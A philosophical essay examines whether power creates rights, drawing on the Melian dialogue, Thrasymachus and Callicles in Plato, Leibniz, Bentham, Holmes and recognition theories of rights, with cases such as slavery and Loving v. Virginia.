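# Whether Might Makes Right

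## What "might makes right" can mean

Might, or power, is the ability to get one's way against resistance, by force or credible threat. In its strongest form, the proverb "might makes right" means that this ability alone creates rights, so whoever can take a thing and keep it gains a right to it. Hardly anyone believes that a mugger gains a right to the wallet he steals. The idea is harder to dismiss for states, many of which hold land that somebody once took by force, and whose laws people still treat as binding.

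The opposing thesis is that power determines what happens, such as who holds the land, whose orders people follow, and which rules soldiers enforce, but not whether any of it is right. On this view, that is a separate moral question, and the powerful are subject to the same moral standards as everyone else.

In English the phrase began as a complaint. Carruthers (2020), in *The Sayings of the Four Philosophers*, discusses an anonymous satire on King Edward II, probably from 1311, in which "might is right" appears alongside the claims that day is night and that fighting is fleeing, all of them signs of a country without law. A 1557 poem in Verse Miscellanies Online's *Tottel sig. Aaiiiiv* has "Trouth is folly: and might is right" in a similar list, which also includes "The bad is good: darknesse is light". The wording with "makes" occurs in Josuah Sylvester's 1614 translation of Smith's *Micro-cosmo-graphia*,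 a Latin poem by an English preacher. In 1846 the American pacifist Adin Ballou used the phrase bitterly to describe the use of brute force to save a losing argument. People still often use it sarcastically or attribute it to an opponent, according to the usage note in Wiktionary's *might makes right*.

### Three readings

Much of the confusion about "might makes right" comes from the verb "makes," which can be read in three ways. It can express a cause, as in "propaganda makes people loyal"; a definition, as in "three straight sides make a figure a triangle"; or a justification, as in "a promise makes a debt."

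On the descriptive reading, "might makes right" means that the strong decide which rules get enforced and, over time, which rules people believe in. Someone can accept this claim without approving or condemning what it describes. Historians can check it case by case.

On the conceptual reading, "right" just means whatever the strong command. Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, says something similar when he calls justice the interest of the stronger. No historical evidence could count for or against the conceptual reading, since it concerns the meaning of a word.

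On the normative reading, the strong are entitled to what they can take, and others ought to let them take it.

People can easily slide from one reading of the maxim to another without noticing. In a short essay, Crooks sensibly separates a descriptive version from a normative one, but words the descriptive version as the claim that those with power "define the law or morality". "Define" could mean that the powerful get others to accept their morality, or that something is moral simply because they say so. A reader who agrees to the first, milder claim may later appear to have agreed to the second.

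The descriptive reading can be true while the normative reading is false, as the satire on Edward II shows. In October 1311, under pressure from the barons, the king signed an ordinance promising to respect old limits on royal power. He then disregarded it to impose his favourite, Piers Gaveston. Carruthers explains that the poem likens the ordinance to a charter of wax that melts in front of a fire. The poet plainly thinks that the king had the power to break his word, or there would be nothing to complain about, but that he had no right to. Those two thoughts are consistent, but if the normative reading followed from the descriptive one, the poet would be contradicting himself, and so would anyone who has ever complained of an injustice that succeeded.

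Adding more facts does not close the gap. Suppose that the king wins every battle, that every court obeys him and that after two generations of schooling everyone in the country thinks he is entitled to rule. These are still facts about enforcement and belief. Concluding that he *is* entitled requires a further premise, such as that people ought to give way to whoever is strongest, and that premise restates the normative reading. One could reply that being entitled just means that everyone thinks you are, but this would require an argument that a whole country can never be mistaken about justice.

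The conceptual reading closes this gap only by definition. If "right" means what the strong lay down, then the strong are right, but this gives no one a new reason to obey them. Someone who already knows that the king is the strongest, and what he has ordered, learns nothing more on hearing that he is "right" in this sense.

The independence also holds in the other direction, since a person could think that the strong deserve to rule while living in a country where the weak have united to stop them.

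### The village well

"Right" is as slippery as "makes". An example helps here. An armed band drives the people of a village away from their well, posts guards, and holds the well for fifty years. One can ask four things about this:

1. Is the band at liberty to drink?
2. Do the villagers have a duty to keep away?
3. Would a court uphold the band's title?
4. Do the villagers still have a complaint?

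When people ask whether the band has "a right" to the well, they may mean any of the four questions. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed the terms used to distinguish the first two.

Hohfeld called a liberty a privilege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that a person has a privilege to do something if and only if that person has no duty not to do it. Someone who picks up a shell on a beach has a right to take it in this limited sense, because they had no duty to leave it there. The band's guards make it able to drink, which is different from having a liberty to drink. If the well belongs to the villagers, the band has a duty to leave it alone and breaks that duty by drinking.

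But suppose that nobody has any duties about the well. Thomas Hobbes imagined such a condition, the "state of nature", in which people live without government. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, everyone there has an unlimited liberty of self-defence and nobody has a right against attack. The band and the villagers would then all be at liberty to drink, and a villager who slipped past the guards at night would do nothing wrong. A bare liberty to do something is compatible with other people's liberty to get in the way, so it would not entitle the band to keep the water to itself. For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* questions whether a bare liberty is a right at all.

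The band wants a claim-right, a right that puts someone else under a duty to its holder. An employee has a claim-right to wages because the employer owes the duty to pay them *to the employee*. A villager may stay away from the well because she is afraid, or because she thinks she has a duty to stay away, since the band would take revenge on her neighbours. She would owe that duty to her neighbours, so it would not give the band a claim-right. Whether the band has one depends on whether she would still wrong it by drinking if there were no threat to her or her neighbours, because the guards were asleep and nobody would ever miss the water.

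Hohfeld's scheme also includes what he called a "power", the ability to change people's rights and duties, as an owner does by selling or anybody does by making a promise. Legal theorists also call this a "normative power", which avoids confusion with force. Someone who thinks that the band became the owner *by seizing* the well is treating the seizure as the exercise of such a power, which shifts duties from the band to the villagers as a sale would have done. It is fairly clear why a sale shifts duties, since the seller had a claim and agreed to part with it. The villagers agreed to nothing, so a defender of the band has to say what takes the place of their agreement.

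Liberties and claim-rights both come in legal and moral versions. A legal right is one that a working legal system recognises, whatever its moral standing. A moral right is one that is said to hold whether or not any law or power recognises it. So "the band has a right to the well" can mean at least four things:

| | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | No law in force forbids the band to drink. | The band does no wrong by drinking. |
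| Claim-right | The law requires the villagers to keep away. | A villager who drinks wrongs the band. |

The question about the court belongs in the legal column, and the answer depends on whose court it is. A tribunal set up by the band would uphold the band's title on the first day, while the court of a government that still regarded the band as outlaws might never do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a legal right is valid if, for example, the courts or the legislature recognise it, whether or not they were correct in law to do so. Judges make errors of law, so a valid right can lack a legal justification. Even lawyers, then, distinguish what the authorities uphold from what they ought to uphold. A right that is both valid and legally justified may still be a right to do something morally wrong. The encyclopedia's example is the use of tax havens.

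A ruling for the band therefore doesn't change whether the villagers have a complaint. They have one if they had a moral claim-right to the well and still have it. Fifty years may have changed that. Most of the people who seized the well are dead, and their grandchildren have grown up beside it and know no other home. Many people will feel that these grandchildren have acquired some right to it, and perhaps they have. But the band had all the might it needed on the first evening. If it had no right then and has one now, something besides might must have caused the change, such as the passage of time, the lives people have built around the well, or the general need for ownership to be settled at some point.

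### Athens and Melos

The best-known ancient text on the subject, a dialogue in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, is good practice for telling the readings apart. In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian force landed on Melos, an island that Sparta had colonised. Thucydides puts the force at thirty-eight ships and about 3,400 soldiers. The Melians had stayed neutral until Athens plundered their territory. Before the fighting started, Athenian envoys met the island's magistrates. Thucydides presents this meeting in the dialogue, but nobody can now tell how much of it was actually spoken.

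The Athenian envoys begin by saying they will not pretend that Athens has a right to its empire because it defeated the Persians, or that Melos has wronged it. In return, they want the Melians not to talk about justice. They say both sides know that right "is only in question between equals in power", and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

The envoys qualify this with "as the world goes", which suggests they are describing how people behave, not claiming a right. On this descriptive reading, people argue about justice when neither side can simply compel the other, and do not bother when one side can. A bolder interpretation is that justice does not apply between unequals, but Athens would gain little from that. If the strong and the weak owe each other nothing, Melos has no claim-right against attack, but Athens has no claim-right to submission either,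 and the Melians are as much at liberty to fight as the Athenians are to invade. The rest of the dialogue fits this. The envoys repeatedly tell the Melians that resistance would be foolish, but never that it would be wrong. They insist that the issue is survival, not honour or shame.

The Athenians' other famous statement answers the Melians' hope that the gods will favour them as "just men fighting against unjust". The Athenians are not worried, because they believe that gods, and know that men, "rule wherever they can" by a necessary law of their nature. Such a law is a regularity, like water running downhill, and a regularity entitles nobody to anything. Still, the envoys seem to offer it as an excuse when they say that they did not invent the law and that the Melians would act the same way if they had the same power. If the excuse worked, it would show that Athens had a liberty to rule,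 meaning that it did no wrong by ruling, but not that Melos had a duty to be ruled. The excuse is also a poor one, because the fact that everyone would do something if they could shows only that the temptation is common.

One of the envoys' less famous remarks complicates the descriptive reading. The Melians ask whether Athens's subjects think it fair to treat a neutral island like a rebel colony. The envoys answer that the subjects see no difference in right between the two, and believe that any city still free is free because it is strong. If so, Athens decided which rules were enforced and made its subjects obey, but apparently without convincing them that it had any right to rule.

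The Melians protest at the outset that the Athenians have come to be "judges in your own cause", so the Melians can expect only war if they win the argument and slavery if they lose it. The Athenians tell them to speak only of interest, so they argue for justice in those terms. Everyone, they say, benefits from a "common protection", the freedom of people in danger to appeal to what is fair and right. They add that Athens has as great a stake in it as anyone, because it would face terrible vengeance if it fell. This argument gives the strong a prudent reason to respect rights, since they may not stay strong, but it does not assert that Melos has any rights. The Melians come closest to asserting that when they call themselves just. They also offer to stay neutral, but Athens refuses, saying that its subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. In the end the Melians decline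 to give up the freedom of a city they say is seven hundred years old.

The Athenians built a wall around the town and besieged it. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, but no help came from Sparta. They surrendered in the winter, after Athenian reinforcements arrived and someone inside the town betrayed them. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

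So the envoys had been right about Sparta, and the Melians' hope of good fortune from the gods came to nothing. But no siege could refute the Melians' statement that they were just men fighting unjust ones, because it was not a forecast. The colonists went on to hold Melos much as the band holds the well, except that hardly any Melians remained to object. If the lack of objectors improved the colonists' title, a conqueror could perfect a doubtful claim by killing everyone who disputed it.

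## Right as what the powerful command or enforce

This would be no objection to someone who thinks that "right" simply means what the strong lay down. On that view, Athens had a right to Melos once nobody there could disobey it, and anyone who doubted this right was misusing the word. A related modern view is that people have only the rights that their society recognises or their state enforces.

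### Thrasymachus's three statements

The best-known ancient version comes from Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who was working in Athens by 427 BC, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus*. Nearly all the evidence for his views on justice comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which he is a character, and nobody knows how much Plato invented.

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is "nothing else than the advantage of the stronger". Socrates pretends to think he means bodily strength, and asks whether beef is just for everyone because it is good for a champion fighter. Thrasymachus explains that by "the stronger" he means governments. Tyrants, democrats and aristocrats all make laws that suit themselves, tell their subjects that obeying these laws is just, and punish anyone who disobeys. He concludes that justice everywhere is the advantage of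 the ruler. Later, when the argument is going badly for him, he adds that justice is "the other fellow's good", meaning that just people benefit somebody else at their own expense.

The three statements agree about a subject's actions. A farmer who pays a tyrant's tax in full benefits someone who is stronger, who is the ruler and who is another person. The statements conflict when the tyrant himself acts. If he seizes the farmer's land, he serves the advantage of the stronger and of the ruler, so two of the statements imply that the seizure is just. But he does not serve another person, so the third implies that it is unjust.

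Thrasymachus himself calls tyranny the most complete form of injustice, and he admires it. He says people have ugly names for burglars and temple-robbers, but when a man enslaves a whole city they call him happy and blessed. He thinks the tyrant does wrong on such a scale that nobody can punish him for it. The speech suggests almost the opposite of the view that might makes right, which many readers have attributed to Thrasymachus.

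In *Thrasymachus and the Relational Conception of Authority*, Long removes the conflict by reading "the stronger" as "whoever is stronger than the person acting". Long compares this to respect for parents, which children show by revering their own parents, not a fixed group called "the parents". Zeus could not show it by revering himself. Similarly, the farmer acts justly by serving the tyrant, but the tyrant could act justly only by serving someone stronger still. This fits what Thrasymachus says about tyranny and explains why he says "the stronger" and not "the strong". On Long's reading, Thrasymachus calls the weak just when they give way but never says that the strong are entitled to what they get, so the tyrant has no right to what he takes.

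### Rulers who make mistakes

Socrates does not attack the conflict over the tyrant. He gets Thrasymachus to agree to three other things:

1. It is just for subjects to do whatever their rulers order.
2. It is just to do what is to the rulers' advantage.
3. Rulers sometimes make mistakes, and order what is to their own disadvantage.

Suppose a tyrant misjudges the harvest and bans the grain imports that would have fed his army. A merchant who obeys the ban acts justly, because the ruler ordered it, but he also harms the ruler, and Thrasymachus defined justice as what benefits the ruler. Thrasymachus therefore cannot consistently hold that obeying rulers is just, that justice is what benefits them, and that rulers sometimes mistake what benefits them.

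Cleitophon, who is listening, suggests Thrasymachus meant that justice is what the stronger *believes* to be to his advantage. On this reading, the merchant acts justly by obeying the ban, even though it is foolish. This would make Thrasymachus consistent, but the ruler's real advantage would no longer matter. Justice would amount to obeying orders, so none of a ruler's orders could be unjust, even the stupid ones. This is the purest form of the view that the powerful make right by definition.

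Socrates is willing to discuss this version, but Thrasymachus rejects it. He instead denies that rulers make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* calls this surprising, because they obviously do. He argues that people speak loosely when they say that a doctor or an accountant has made a mistake. Strictly speaking, a doctor who gets a case wrong is not acting as a doctor, because his knowledge has failed him. In the same strict sense, a ruler never errs, and he orders what is best for himself, which his subjects must do.

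This restores consistency but creates a serious problem. The merchant now has to work out whether the ban really benefits the tyrant before he can know whether it is just to obey it. If it does not, the tyrant was not, strictly speaking, ruling when he issued it, even though his soldiers are still at the harbour. Thrasymachus began with the people who hold power in actual cities, but his account now depends on an expert who may not exist. Might makes right only when the powerful also judge their own interests correctly.

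### Doctors, shepherds and thieves

Socrates now uses Thrasymachus' ideal ruler to argue against him. He argues that a doctor in the strict sense is a healer, not a collector of fees. Medicine aims at the good of the body, horsemanship at the good of horses, and a pilot's skill at the good of the sailors. Each art also has command over what it cares for, and is in that sense the stronger party. So every art seeks the advantage of the weaker, and if ruling is an art, the true ruler seeks the good of his subjects.

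Thrasymachus replies that shepherds fatten their flocks for their own profit or their masters', and that rulers think about their subjects in the same way. Socrates answers that a shepherd, as a shepherd, only cares for the sheep, and that he acts as a businessman when he sells them. He adds that people demand a reward for ruling, whether money, honour or avoiding rule by someone worse, and that they would not need one if ruling itself benefited them.

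Socrates' comparison of ruling to arts like medicine is a fair reply to Thrasymachus' claim about the ruler in the strict sense. Paul Shorey, in his notes to Plato's *Republic* (1930), says that anyone who replaces the actual man with an ideal one must do so consistently. The comparison is weak as an argument about ruling in general, because Socrates chose helpful arts. Safe-cracking also takes skill, but it does not aim at the good of the safe's owner. Thrasymachus could have answered this by saying that ruling is more like safe-cracking than medicine.

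Socrates has a better argument from the arts. A musician tuning a lyre tries to get the strings right, not to outdo other musicians. Socrates concludes, much too quickly, that just people are wise and unjust people ignorant. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the example does challenge an assumption behind everything Thrasymachus says. He assumes that one person can gain only what another loses, whereas two musicians can both play in tune.

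Socrates then asks whether a city, an army or a gang of thieves could achieve anything if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus agrees that it could not. Socrates infers that completely unjust people could not act together at all, and that even a successful gang must have some justice in it, or its members would have robbed each other as well as their victims.

This shows that a group's power over outsiders depends on some restraint among its own members, which is a problem for the view that power exists before any rules. But that restraint doesn't protect the group's victims. The band at the well could share the water with perfect fairness among its members and still keep the villagers away.

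Long thinks that Thrasymachus concedes a more basic point by letting Socrates talk of people being just *to one another*. If justice always means serving someone stronger, two thieves who are equals cannot show it to each other. Thrasymachus could have replied that an equal split is neither just nor unjust, but this would have been hard to believe. He calls it justice when a subject refrains from robbing the ruler, and it would be odd to withhold the word when one thief refrains from robbing another. Thieves who quarrel over loot also use words like "fair" without meaning "good for whoever is in charge".

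### A definition or an exposure

Some scholars think Thrasymachus was defining justice, either as the advantage of the stronger or as obedience to the law. Others think he was exposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the second interpretation. On this account, Thrasymachus uses "justice" in the ordinary Greek sense of keeping the law and not grabbing more than one's share, then points out who benefits when people behave this way. In his view, rulers use talk of justice to control their subjects, and a just person is someone who has been fooled by it.

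A large advantage of the exposure reading is that it explains how Thrasymachus can call a tyrant's robberies unjust. He could not do so if "just" meant "good for the ruler". The reading also explains why the argument from mistakes seems like a trick. A definition has to hold in every case, so one ruler who mistakenly makes a law that harms him refutes it. But someone who observes that governments write laws for their own benefit can admit that they sometimes fail. However, Thrasymachus does invite Socrates to refute his slogan, and he presents and defends it as if it were a definition.

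The cases of the tyrant, the blundering ruler and the honest thieves refute the slogan as a definition of justice. Socrates' arguments leave it largely unrefuted as an exposure of how governments use the word "justice". He never shows that actual governments use the word for anyone's benefit but their own, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato's own politics supports the charge. Socrates' last argument, that the soul needs justice in order to live well, is about whether justice benefits the just person. At the end of the conversation he complains that he knows nothing, because he argued about the benefits of justice before finding out what it is.

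But the exposure is only descriptive. It gives Athenians a reason to be suspicious when politicians talk about justice, but does not give the politicians a right to anything. Callicles, in another of Plato's dialogues, makes the normative claim that the strong deserve more.

### The powerful judge and the powerless one

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked Thrasymachus's definition in a French essay of about 1703, which Celi Hirata has translated into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024). Leibniz argues that if the definition were correct, the highest court could never pass an unjust sentence, and nobody could blame a wicked man who had enough power. The same action could also be just or unjust depending on the judges, which he calls ridiculous.

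Blank (2006), in *Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept*, illustrates the remark about judges with a case in which two judges, one powerful and one powerless, both call the same action just. Blank says that, according to the definition, the action is just if the powerful judge calls it just, but not if the powerless judge does.

A follower of Thrasymachus can answer this as it stands. When both judges call the action just, the powerful judge makes it just by saying so, and the powerless judge correctly reports that it is. Many ordinary statements work this way. A registrar who declares two people married makes them married, but a guest who says the same words at the same moment does not.

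The case is more damaging if one pictures the powerful judge before she has decided. A man has broken down his neighbour's door, and she wants to know whether he acted justly. She asks whether the house was on fire and whether anyone was inside. If "just" means "what the powerful judge declares just", she is wasting her time, since whatever she says will be correct. Powerful and powerless judges alike ask such questions because they think the verdict ought to depend on the answers, and that they could get it wrong.

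Leibniz's complaint that justice would vary with the judge applies to right but not to law. Nobody finds it ridiculous that an action is legal in one country and a crime in the next. Leibniz can accept this because he thinks his opponents have confused right with law. Power establishes and maintains law, so a law can be unjust if the people in power lack wisdom or goodwill, whereas an unjust right would be a contradiction.

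Leibniz argues that people already draw this distinction when they talk about tyrants. Dionysius the Elder ruled in Sicily, destroyed many honest men and held on to power. His son was less cruel, but lost the throne and ended up as a schoolmaster in Corinth. No one concludes that the father's actions were more just because he got away with them. Leibniz says that anyone who calls whatever pleases the powerful "just" is using the word differently from everyone else.

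According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, Leibniz held that justice rests on reason and not on the will of any superior, even God. But Hirata quotes a work of 1666 in which the young Leibniz accepts Thrasymachus's definition in God's case. He rejected it among humans for the practical reason that no human is simply stronger than another, since a weak man can kill a strong one.

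The point about language is decisive against anyone who claims to be reporting what "just" means, but it has less force against someone who understands what people mean by a right that no law has granted and thinks no such rights exist.

### No right without recognition

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought that the laws governments make are the only source of rights, though he was hardly less cynical about government than Thrasymachus. Shorey cites Bentham's remark that, whatever governments ought to aim at, each of them actually aims at the greatest happiness of the governors. In *Anarchical Fallacies*, written in the 1790s against the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, Bentham called natural rights nonsense, and natural rights that no government may cancel "nonsense upon stilts".

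Bentham argued that a law gives one person a right by putting other people under a duty and threatening to punish them if they break it. Without a lawgiver there is no law, and so there are no rights. He thought that people who claim a natural right are giving a reason for wishing that the law would grant them one. "Want is not supply," he wrote, "hunger is not bread," meaning that a reason for wishing that a right existed does not create it.

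Bentham judged laws by their effect on people's happiness, and spent much of his life trying to change them. He did not think a law was good just because it was the law. In his view, the powerful can create a legal right by legislating, but whether they should have created it depends on its effect on happiness.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1841–1935) was more interested in courts than in lawgivers. In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture, he advised students to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes held that to say someone has a legal duty is to predict that a court will make him suffer if he fails to do something, and he explained legal rights in the same way. In a 1918 essay he wrote that, for legal purposes, a right is just a prophecy, imagined as a thing, that public force will be used against people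 who interfere with it. He admitted that people will fight for their rights, but he did not think this showed that the rights existed before the law, since a dog will also fight for his bone.

This is a good description of what a client wants from a lawyer but, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and others have pointed out, a poor one of what a judge does. Like Leibniz's powerful judge wondering about the broken door, a judge who is trying to decide whether someone has a right cannot settle the question by predicting her own decision.

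Holmes based rights on force, but other philosophers base them on social recognition. The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green (1836–1882) held that people have a right to do something only if their society recognises their doing it as part of a common good. Force cannot produce this kind of recognition, so Green was not defending a version of "might makes right". But under his theory, a powerful majority might keep people from having rights just by refusing to recognise them. The American philosopher Derrick Darby accepts something close to this in *Rights, Race, and Recognition* (2009), where he argues that even moral rights depend on social recognition. He also argues that one can condemn slavery without saying that it violated rights the enslaved already had.

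*Rights Are Forged*, a recent online piece, argues that rights are preferences that people are willing to enforce by coercion and consider it ethical to enforce. Enforcement does not require a state, since someone who defends herself is also enforcing a preference. Institutions write rights down and defend them, but do not create them.

### A woman who runs away

Suppose a woman held as a slave under Virginia law ran away in 1850. The Fugitive Slave Act of that year required federal officials to help return her, even from a free state. Did she have a right to leave?

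| View | What a right needs | Her right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham | A law that grants it | None |
| Holmes (legal rights only) | A prediction that courts will protect it | None |
| Green | Social recognition of it as part of a common good | Some, through her ties to other people |
| Darby | Social recognition | None from a society that refuses to recognise it, though slavery is still wrong |
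| *Rights Are Forged* | Someone willing to enforce it, who thinks this ethical | Depends on whether she or anyone else will fight for it |

If rights exist only where a state or society upholds them, then slavery violated nobody's rights wherever it was legal and accepted. A 2024 post on Econlib, an economics website, treats that conclusion as absurd. On the same view of rights, the Supreme Court's notorious claim in *Dred Scott* (1857) that Black Americans "had no rights which the white man was bound to respect" would have been factually correct.

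Bentham and Darby can both reply, correctly, that slavery was wrong anyway, but this leaves out that a slaveholder wrongs the woman he enslaves. She has a claim-right against him to her freedom and her unpaid wages. By contrast, someone who burns down an ancient forest for fun does wrong, but perhaps doesn't wrong the trees.

When Britain passed its 1833 law abolishing slavery in most of its colonies, Parliament provided £20 million to compensate the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. If all rights are legal rights, only the slaveholders had lost any, and Parliament compensated them. Bentham's followers could object that the money would have done more good elsewhere, but by the same reasoning any rich person's money would do more good in the hands of any poor person. Anyone who thinks the slaveholders should have paid the people they enslaved, because those people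 owned their labour, is relying on a claim that no law of the time recognised.

Green did not want to say that she had no rights. He argued that an enslaved person already lives among people, including other slaves, who treat each other as having claims, and that the state's refusal to acknowledge these claims does not abolish them. This is more humane, but it is odd that the recognition comes from her family and not from the man who was supposed to respect her claim to freedom. If their recognition can put him under a duty, then a right can hold against a person who rejects it and a state that punishes anyone who acts on it. And someone whose captors had sold away her whole family, leaving nobody to recognise her claim, would apparently have less of a right than this woman did.

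*Rights Are Forged* makes an enslaved woman's rights depend on her own courage or someone else's. If years of beatings have left her unwilling to resist, and no one else will, she has none. Her owner wants to keep her and is very willing to enforce that preference, and many slaveholders thought it ethical to do so. By the same test, he has a right to keep her. The piece describes rights as relative to the agent, so both of them could have one, but then knowing who has a right does not settle which of them ought to give way.

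### "They should have had the right"

The Econlib post grew out of an argument about a different case, *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). In 1958 Richard Loving, a white man, and Mildred Jeter, a woman of Black and Native American descent, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a crime. A judge sentenced them to a year in prison but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for twenty-five years. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage.

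A commenter on the site had maintained that the Lovings had no right to marry before the courts said so, but added that they "should have had" it. The post suggests that this addition nearly ends the dispute. If they should have had the right, it was wrong for the state to stop them, and that is all many people mean by saying they had a right. The two sides agree about what matters and disagree about a word. The post gives the example of a hermit who lives beyond the reach of any government or custom. Almost everyone would agree that it is wrong to take his belongings, including people who would refuse to call this a violation of his rights.

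This is a generous way to read an opponent, and sometimes it must be correct. But "should have had" can mean either that having something would have been good or that people had a claim to it. A town should have had a hospital, in the first sense, if a hospital would have done a lot of good there. It doesn't follow that the residents had a claim to one, or that anyone wronged them by spending the money on a bridge. If the Lovings should have had the right to marry only in this first sense, then Virginia had a bad law and would have done well to replace it. That is what Bentham called a reason for wishing there were a right, and it restores only part of what the theory denies, because the Lovings would have had no more standing to complain in 1959 than anybody else who disliked the law.

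The phrase can also mean that Virginia *owed* it to the Lovings to let them marry, and wronged them by putting them on trial. In that case the commenter has brought back the full moral claim-right without calling it one. Asking him whether the Lovings had a complaint of their own while the law was still in force would show which he means.

In a comment on the post, a reader called Dylan raised a doubt about both meanings. He wrote that saying a right should exist may be no more than "stating a personal preference". If so, the problem extends far beyond rights, because calling slavery wrong would also only report the speaker's tastes. A person can hold this view, but cannot use it to defend the halfway position that unenforced rights are imaginary but what the law *should* say is real.

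Campaigners against slavery and segregation said that governments were violating people's rights. If a right exists only once the authorities enforce it, their claim was false until they won, when they no longer needed to make it. On this view, they were asking for something new, as one might ask for a lower tax, and the authorities could have refused without taking away anything that belonged to the people asking.

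A defender of the enforcement view could answer that this is how rights come about. People demand and struggle for them, and eventually a government gives in. That is often accurate as history, but it means reformers can't give what most of them thought was the best reason for giving in, that the people concerned already had a claim to be free or to marry. They would have to argue from the general happiness or from the trouble they could cause. Those can be good arguments, but the first fails whenever oppressing a small group makes everyone else happy enough to outweigh the group's suffering.

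*Loving* is awkward for Holmes even if one considers only the law. A lawyer who told the couple in January 1959 that they would lose would have been right, so by Holmes's test they had no legal right to live together in Virginia as husband and wife. But in 1967 the Supreme Court held that Virginia's ban on interracial marriage violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which had been part of the Constitution since 1868. The people who wrote the amendment might not have agreed, but by the Court's reasoning the Lovings already had that right in 1959, and the Virginia judge was wrong to deny it.

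### Having a right and having it secured

Much of the appeal of the enforcement view comes from confusing having a right with having it enforced. If someone steals a bicycle and the police never find it, the owner still has a right to it. That right may be worthless, but it is different from having no right at all. Because of it, she could demand the bicycle back if she saw it in the street ten years later, which a passer-by could not do.

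One can accept this and still think that rights depend on enforcement in general. On this view, she owns the bicycle because a working law of property usually protects owners, even if it failed to protect her. That is a sensible account of legal rights, but it does not explain the case of the woman in Virginia, where the law was working as its makers intended.

Bentham was right that hunger is not bread, but a man who is hungry because someone stole his bread still has a claim to some. Whether a hungry person has such a claim depends on how he came to be hungry and what others owe him, so we can't tell just from the fact that he is hungry and has no bread.

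Even legal rights can go unenforced for decades. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution prohibited the states from denying people the vote because of their race. For most of the next century, officials across the South used rigged tests, poll taxes and violence to keep most Black citizens from voting. Anyone in Alabama in 1930 could have predicted that a Black farmer who tried to register would probably be refused. When marchers set out from Selma in 1965, they asked the federal government to enforce a right that had been in the Constitution for ninety-five years. They could not have appealed to that right if it existed only when it was enforced.

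## Strength and success as proof of a title to rule

Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, thinks that superior people ought by nature to rule, whatever the law says, and that strength shows who they are. Like the abolitionists, he thinks people can have rights that the law denies them, but he means the strong. He does not think that power is right by definition, or that a right exists only once someone enforces it.

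### Callicles on nature and law

Nobody knows whether Callicles existed. Plato presents him as an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions. He breaks into the conversation after another speaker, Polus, has admitted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Callicles thinks Polus was too embarrassed to say otherwise. He says that doing wrong is more shameful by convention, but suffering it is more shameful by nature, and only a slave would put up with it.

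Callicles blames the weak, who are the majority and make the laws, for the convention that it is unjust to want more than others. They are happy to settle for equality because they cannot get more themselves. They take the best and strongest in childhood, "like young lions", and tame them with talk of equal shares. But one day, he says, a man with enough force will break loose, trample on the rules and make himself master, and that will be natural justice. Whereas Thrasymachus said that laws serve the rulers, Callicles says that they serve the weak, perhaps because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, he is thinking mainly of democracies.

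His evidence comes from animals and from war. By what right, he asks, did the Persian king Xerxes march against Greece, or his father Darius against Scythia? He adds the legend that Hercules drove off Geryon's cattle without paying for them, on the principle that the possessions of the weaker belong to the stronger. The encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Observing nature can show what is naturally just.
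2. The place to observe nature is where human conventions have no hold, which means among animals and between states.
3. There, the strong dominate the weak and take what they have.
4. Therefore it is naturally just for the strong to rule the weak and to have more than they do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise. The Athenian envoys at Melos also said that the strong rule wherever they can, but they did not claim that this gave them a right to rule. Callicles infers such a right because he thinks nature shows both what happens and what is just.

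### The strength of the many

Socrates first asks whether "stronger", "superior" and "better" mean the same thing, and Callicles says they do. Socrates replies that the many must then be superior to the one gifted man, since their laws restrain him, and that their rules must be good by nature. But the many lay down that equal shares are just and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. So if strength shows what is naturally just, ordinary morality is naturally just.

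Callicles' own examples prevent him from replying that a crowd is strong only because its members have agreed to act together, which is itself a convention, and that the gifted man would beat any one of them. Xerxes marched on Greece with an army, and any conquering state is a large number of people acting together. If that counts as natural strength in a Persian army, it is hard to see why it wouldn't in an Athenian assembly.

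Callicles loses his temper and asks whether Socrates thinks a pack of slaves with nothing to recommend them but muscle can make law just by saying something. He says that by "superior" he meant "better" all along. When Socrates asks who the better people are, Callicles says the wiser, and then those who are wise about public affairs and brave enough to carry out their plans. Socrates complains that Callicles never says the same thing twice.

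With this answer, Callicles gives up the claim that might makes right. He now thinks that intelligence and courage entitle people to rule, and strength can only be a sign that someone has them. It is a weak sign, because the outcome of a war also depends on numbers, money and weather. His own examples, Darius and Xerxes, undermine his case, since both of their invasions were notorious failures. Neither king was superior if winning is the test, and Callicles had no reason to bring up their invasions if the test is something else.

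A claim to rule is also different from a claim to a larger share. Socrates imagines a group of people who share a store of food, and one of them is a doctor. The doctor knows best who should eat what, so it makes sense to let him hand out the food, but it doesn't follow that he should eat the most. If he is the frailest person there, he should perhaps eat the least. Socrates asks whether the best weaver should wear the biggest coat and the best shoemaker should walk about in the biggest shoes. Callicles finds this maddening, but he needs an answer. Even if skill at governing is a reason to let someone govern, he still has to show that it is also a reason to give that person a larger share, as he wants it to be.

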